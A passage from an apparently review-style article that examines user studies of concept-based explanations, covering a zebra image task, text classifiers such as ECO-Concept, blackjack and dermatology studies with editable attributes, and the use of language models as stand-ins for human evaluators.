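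People who saw both kinds of explanation did clearly better than the other groups. They also agreed more with one another about what the model would do. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the control group and 0.28 for the group with only global explanations. Global explanations alone didn't help and may have done slight harm, although the evidence for that is weak.

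#### The missing group

The study can't show that local and global explanations work best together, because no group saw local explanations alone. If such a group had also scored 0.82, the global explanation would have added nothing, whereas a score of 0.70 would have meant that nearly all the benefit came from the combination. Shared attributes are meant to let people weight the local scores by the global ones, and some participants said they did this, counting a positive score for "animal" more than a negative score for "colour", but the study has only their own reports as evidence.

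People could also have done well with the local scores without understanding much about the model. The scores were contributions to the output participants had to guess, and participants were told that a positive score made "zebra" more likely and a negative score made it less likely. They could answer "zebra" whenever the bars were large and positive. This would have worked for the zebra–donkey cross, where all six scores were zero and the model's answer was "not zebra".

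Participants don't seem to have relied completely on the trick. Some wondered whether scores of zero meant "not zebra" or whether the list of attributes had left something out. Schrouff and colleagues think this doubt is why the explanations helped so little when the model was wrong. There were only 11 such pictures, and the rise from 0.68 to 0.74 on them wasn't statistically significant.

On pictures where the model agreed with people, the control group was right only 66% of the time, which means they expected the model to fail on about a third of the pictures it got right. The local scores largely corrected this underestimate, which seems to account for most of the gain. That is useful, but an auditor would care more about predicting the model's mistakes.

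The test was also hard for global explanations because every question was about a single picture, and many pictures were unusual. A fairer test would ask about the model's behaviour over a whole class, such as whether it relies on grassy backgrounds to recognise zebras.

#### Predicting a text classifier

Sun and colleagues measured simulatability on beer reviews and news articles by asking participants to guess a model's output for a text and rate their confidence. Participants saw either no explanation or an explanation from one of four methods. The methods were Cockatiel and Concept-Shap, which explain a model after it has been trained, and ProtoTEx and ECO-Concept, which are interpretable by design.

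| Explanation | Beer, correct | Beer, confidence | News, correct | News, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

All four methods improved people's guesses, and ECO-Concept improved them most. Sun and colleagues also conclude that its explanations increase trust, but the confidence ratings hardly support this. On beer reviews, people were slightly more confident with no explanation than with ECO-Concept, even though they got about a fifth of the answers wrong without an explanation and almost none wrong with ECO-Concept.

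The gains may be larger than they would be on other tasks, because Sun and colleagues chose the two tasks on which people did worst without explanations. People may also have improved without understanding the model better, because highlighting the important words could help them classify the news articles themselves. ECO-Concept's classifier labels about 94% of these articles correctly, so anyone who classified them well would usually match it.

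In this study, as in the zebra study, people predicted the model's output for the same input that the explanation described. A harder test would show people explanations for some inputs and then ask them to predict the model's output for new inputs, without explanations. People who did well would have learnt something about the model that carries over to other cases.

### Making decisions with the model

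In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked people to correct a concept bottleneck model's attributes, which Koh and colleagues had only simulated. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues ran one study with lay people playing blackjack and another with doctors diagnosing skin conditions.

#### Blackjack

In blackjack, a player draws cards to get close to a total of 21 without going over. The model predicted attributes such as the player's total and the dealer's first card from a picture of the cards. It then used these attributes to suggest whether to take another card, stop or surrender. The accurate version chose the best move for 98.9% of test pictures. The researchers made an inaccurate version by training it on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design, and it chose the best move for 81.3%.

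The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played one game alone and then 14 with the model. The researchers divided them into eight groups, which used different versions of the model or saw different information. Some saw only the suggested move, and some also saw the predicted attributes. Others also had sliders for changing the attributes, with or without heat maps. Moving a slider immediately updated the suggestion.

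The table shows the percentage of moves that were the best available, whether or not the player won. Players without the model chose the best available move 74.4% of the time, but this was always their first game, so they also had less practice.

| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and attributes | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Sliders too, not used | 86.6 | 75.7 |
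| Sliders too, used | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Sliders and heat maps, sliders not used | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Sliders and heat maps, sliders used | 83.4 | 86.6 |

Seeing the attributes helped by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the inaccurate one. Across both models, a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.042. This is fairly weak evidence, because Furby and colleagues ran several such tests and had only about 13 people in each group.

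It also isn't clear that the attributes helped players by explaining the model. One of them is the player's total, so a novice who saw it no longer had to add up the cards. A more experienced player could compare the model's total with their own and ignore the suggestion if the two differed. Only the second use involves understanding why the model made its suggestion.

Being able to change the attributes had no clear benefit. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who had them but didn't use them (84.3% to 75.7% without heat maps). But players chose whether to use the sliders, and only 23 of the 52 who had them did. Someone who knows blackjack well is more likely to notice that the model has misread a card, and would probably play better anyway. Overall, the difference between players who made changes and those who didn't was not statistically significant.

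Players responded to the model's mistakes. They made about two-thirds of their 243 changes to the inaccurate model. As the games went on, players made fewer changes to attributes that the model had predicted correctly, but they kept making about two changes per sample to incorrect ones.

#### Corrections by people and corrections by computer

People's changes often made the attributes more accurate but, unlike in Koh and colleagues' simulations, mostly did not improve the model's suggestions. The exception was the inaccurate blackjack model, whose suggestions improved or stayed about as good. The accurate model's suggestions got worse. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weigh the attributes differently than people do.

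That may be true, but part of the result has a simpler explanation. Furby and colleagues classified only 83 of the 243 changes as attempts to correct a mistake. The other 160 looked like experiments, in which a player moved a slider part of the way or changed the same attribute repeatedly. A player who changes a correct total to see what happens will briefly make the suggestion worse, but may learn something from it. Simulations contain no such experiments, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

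The measure of trust has a similar problem. Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust, and players agreed with it in 86.7% of cases where they had changed an attribute, compared with 77.1% where they hadn't. The researchers warn that this could be over-trust, because the extra agreement came with better play only when the model was inaccurate. But they counted agreement with any suggestion the model made, before or after a change, so a player who wanted another card could move the sliders until the model suggested taking one and be counted as trusting it.

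#### Dermatology

The other study involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten pictures and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 attributes that dermatologists use, such as "plaque" and "scale". It classified 70% of the pictures in the study correctly.

The participants were right 78.3% of the time. Everyone could see and change the attributes, so the study can't show whether attributes helped. The six participants who also saw heat maps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for the other six, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who changed attributes did about as well as those who didn't (78.6% against 78.0%).

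When participants did not change the attributes, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, above its 70% accuracy. When they did change them, they had agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust that changing the attributes helps to correct. But doctors are more likely to investigate a diagnosis they already doubt, so we would expect less agreement in those cases even if changing the attributes had no effect on trust.

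The setting also differed from a clinic. Participants had one picture per case and no patient history, and they chose between two conditions that usually look quite different.

### Why the studies disagree

Explanations helped people in the text and blackjack studies, but the global explanation in the zebra study did not. The most likely reason is that people in the first two studies received information about each specific case. The zebra study's global explanation was the same for every picture, so participants had to work out which attributes the model would detect in each one.

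Heat maps made FaCT's early-layer attributes easier to interpret, but players with the accurate blackjack model did no better when shown them. These results are compatible, because a heat map shows where an attribute is, and blackjack players can already see the cards.

Earlier studies that Furby and colleagues review had equally mixed results. People preferred explanations based on attributes in some studies but not in others. When people could edit the attributes that a recommendation system used, its accuracy at finding relevant documents rose by between 20% and 47%. But when people could choose which part of a picture a classifier should focus on, they labelled 72.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions. They often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

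One possible reason is that people know more about some of the things they correct than others. Readers know which topics interest them, so their edits to a recommendation profile are nearly always right, but someone labelling unfamiliar pictures may not know which part of the picture matters. This would also fit the blackjack results, where changing attributes seemed most useful when the model had misread cards that anyone could read.

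The studies agree more about cases where the model is wrong. Explanations may help least in these cases, where people most need them. In the zebra study, explanations did not significantly help people with the model's mistakes. In the blackjack study, seeing the attributes helped about half as much with the inaccurate model as with the accurate one, although the groups were too small to be sure of the difference.

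### How many attributes people can use

Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 attributes, even if the model used more. For this reason, they put their own attributes in a scrolling list. But people may prefer a longer list than they can use.

In cases where they changed any attributes, the dermatology participants changed an average of 2.5 out of 22, and the blackjack players changed 2.4. They may have read the whole list and seen no reason to change the rest, so these averages aren't a limit on how many attributes people can understand. But the averages do suggest that the order of a long list matters, since people may act on only a few entries.

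De Santis and colleagues argue for short explanations to avoid overloading users, citing a 1956 psychology paper that put the limit of human short-term memory at about seven items. That limit applies only loosely to explanations, because a reader can look back at the list instead of memorising it.

A short list can also cause problems. The zebra study used six attributes, and participants worried that something was missing. A list of six is easy to read, but if all six scores are zero, the user learns only that the reason is not on the list. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the upper limit on a dictionary's size depends on how many attributes the user can keep track of and how much fidelity they need.

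A dictionary can be large even when each explanation is short. With FLINT's dictionary for small photographs, someone explaining a single decision needs to read only two or three attributes, while an auditor may have to learn all 36. None of the studies above both varied the number of attributes and measured how well people predicted the model's output or made decisions, so there is no good evidence for any particular limit on that number.

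### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Experiments with people are too slow to run on every attribute in a dictionary of thousands, so researchers use other models in place of people, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did with their consistency score.

Sun and colleagues went further and used language models during training. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the ten examples in which an attribute is strongest and describes what they have in common. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the description to highlight relevant words in 100 other examples. If the attribute is easy to describe, the highlights should fall on the words that activate it.

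ECO-Concept's training reduces the difference between the two, giving more weight to attributes that matter more to the predictions. If GPT-4o identifies no meaning in an attribute, training pushes that attribute's activation towards zero. The process repeats until the descriptions stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

ECO-Concept's results with people suggest that this works, since its attributes did best in every odd-one-out test. But automatic scores can't simply replace those tests. Sun and colleagues also scored each method by the share of its attributes that had an identifiable meaning, based on summaries written by a language model. The same method came first on this score and in the human tests for six of the seven collections of text. This agreement is limited evidence for the score, because the method was ECO-Concept each time and its training had rewarded attributes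 that a language model could describe.

The automatic score was less reliable for the other methods. On scientific citations, ProtoTEx scored higher than Cockatiel, with 45% of its attributes having an identifiable meaning compared with 35% of Cockatiel's. Yet people found the odd one out only 35% of the time with ProtoTEx's attributes and 68% of the time with Cockatiel's.

More capable language models won't necessarily fix this. A model that detects patterns most people miss could describe an attribute accurately but still overestimate how easily people would recognise it.

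These substitutes also test only recognition. Researchers could also give a language model a simulatability test, and a good result would show that the explanation contains enough information to predict the output, but not that people would use that information. Participants in the zebra study hesitated over scores of zero, and 29 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders never used them.
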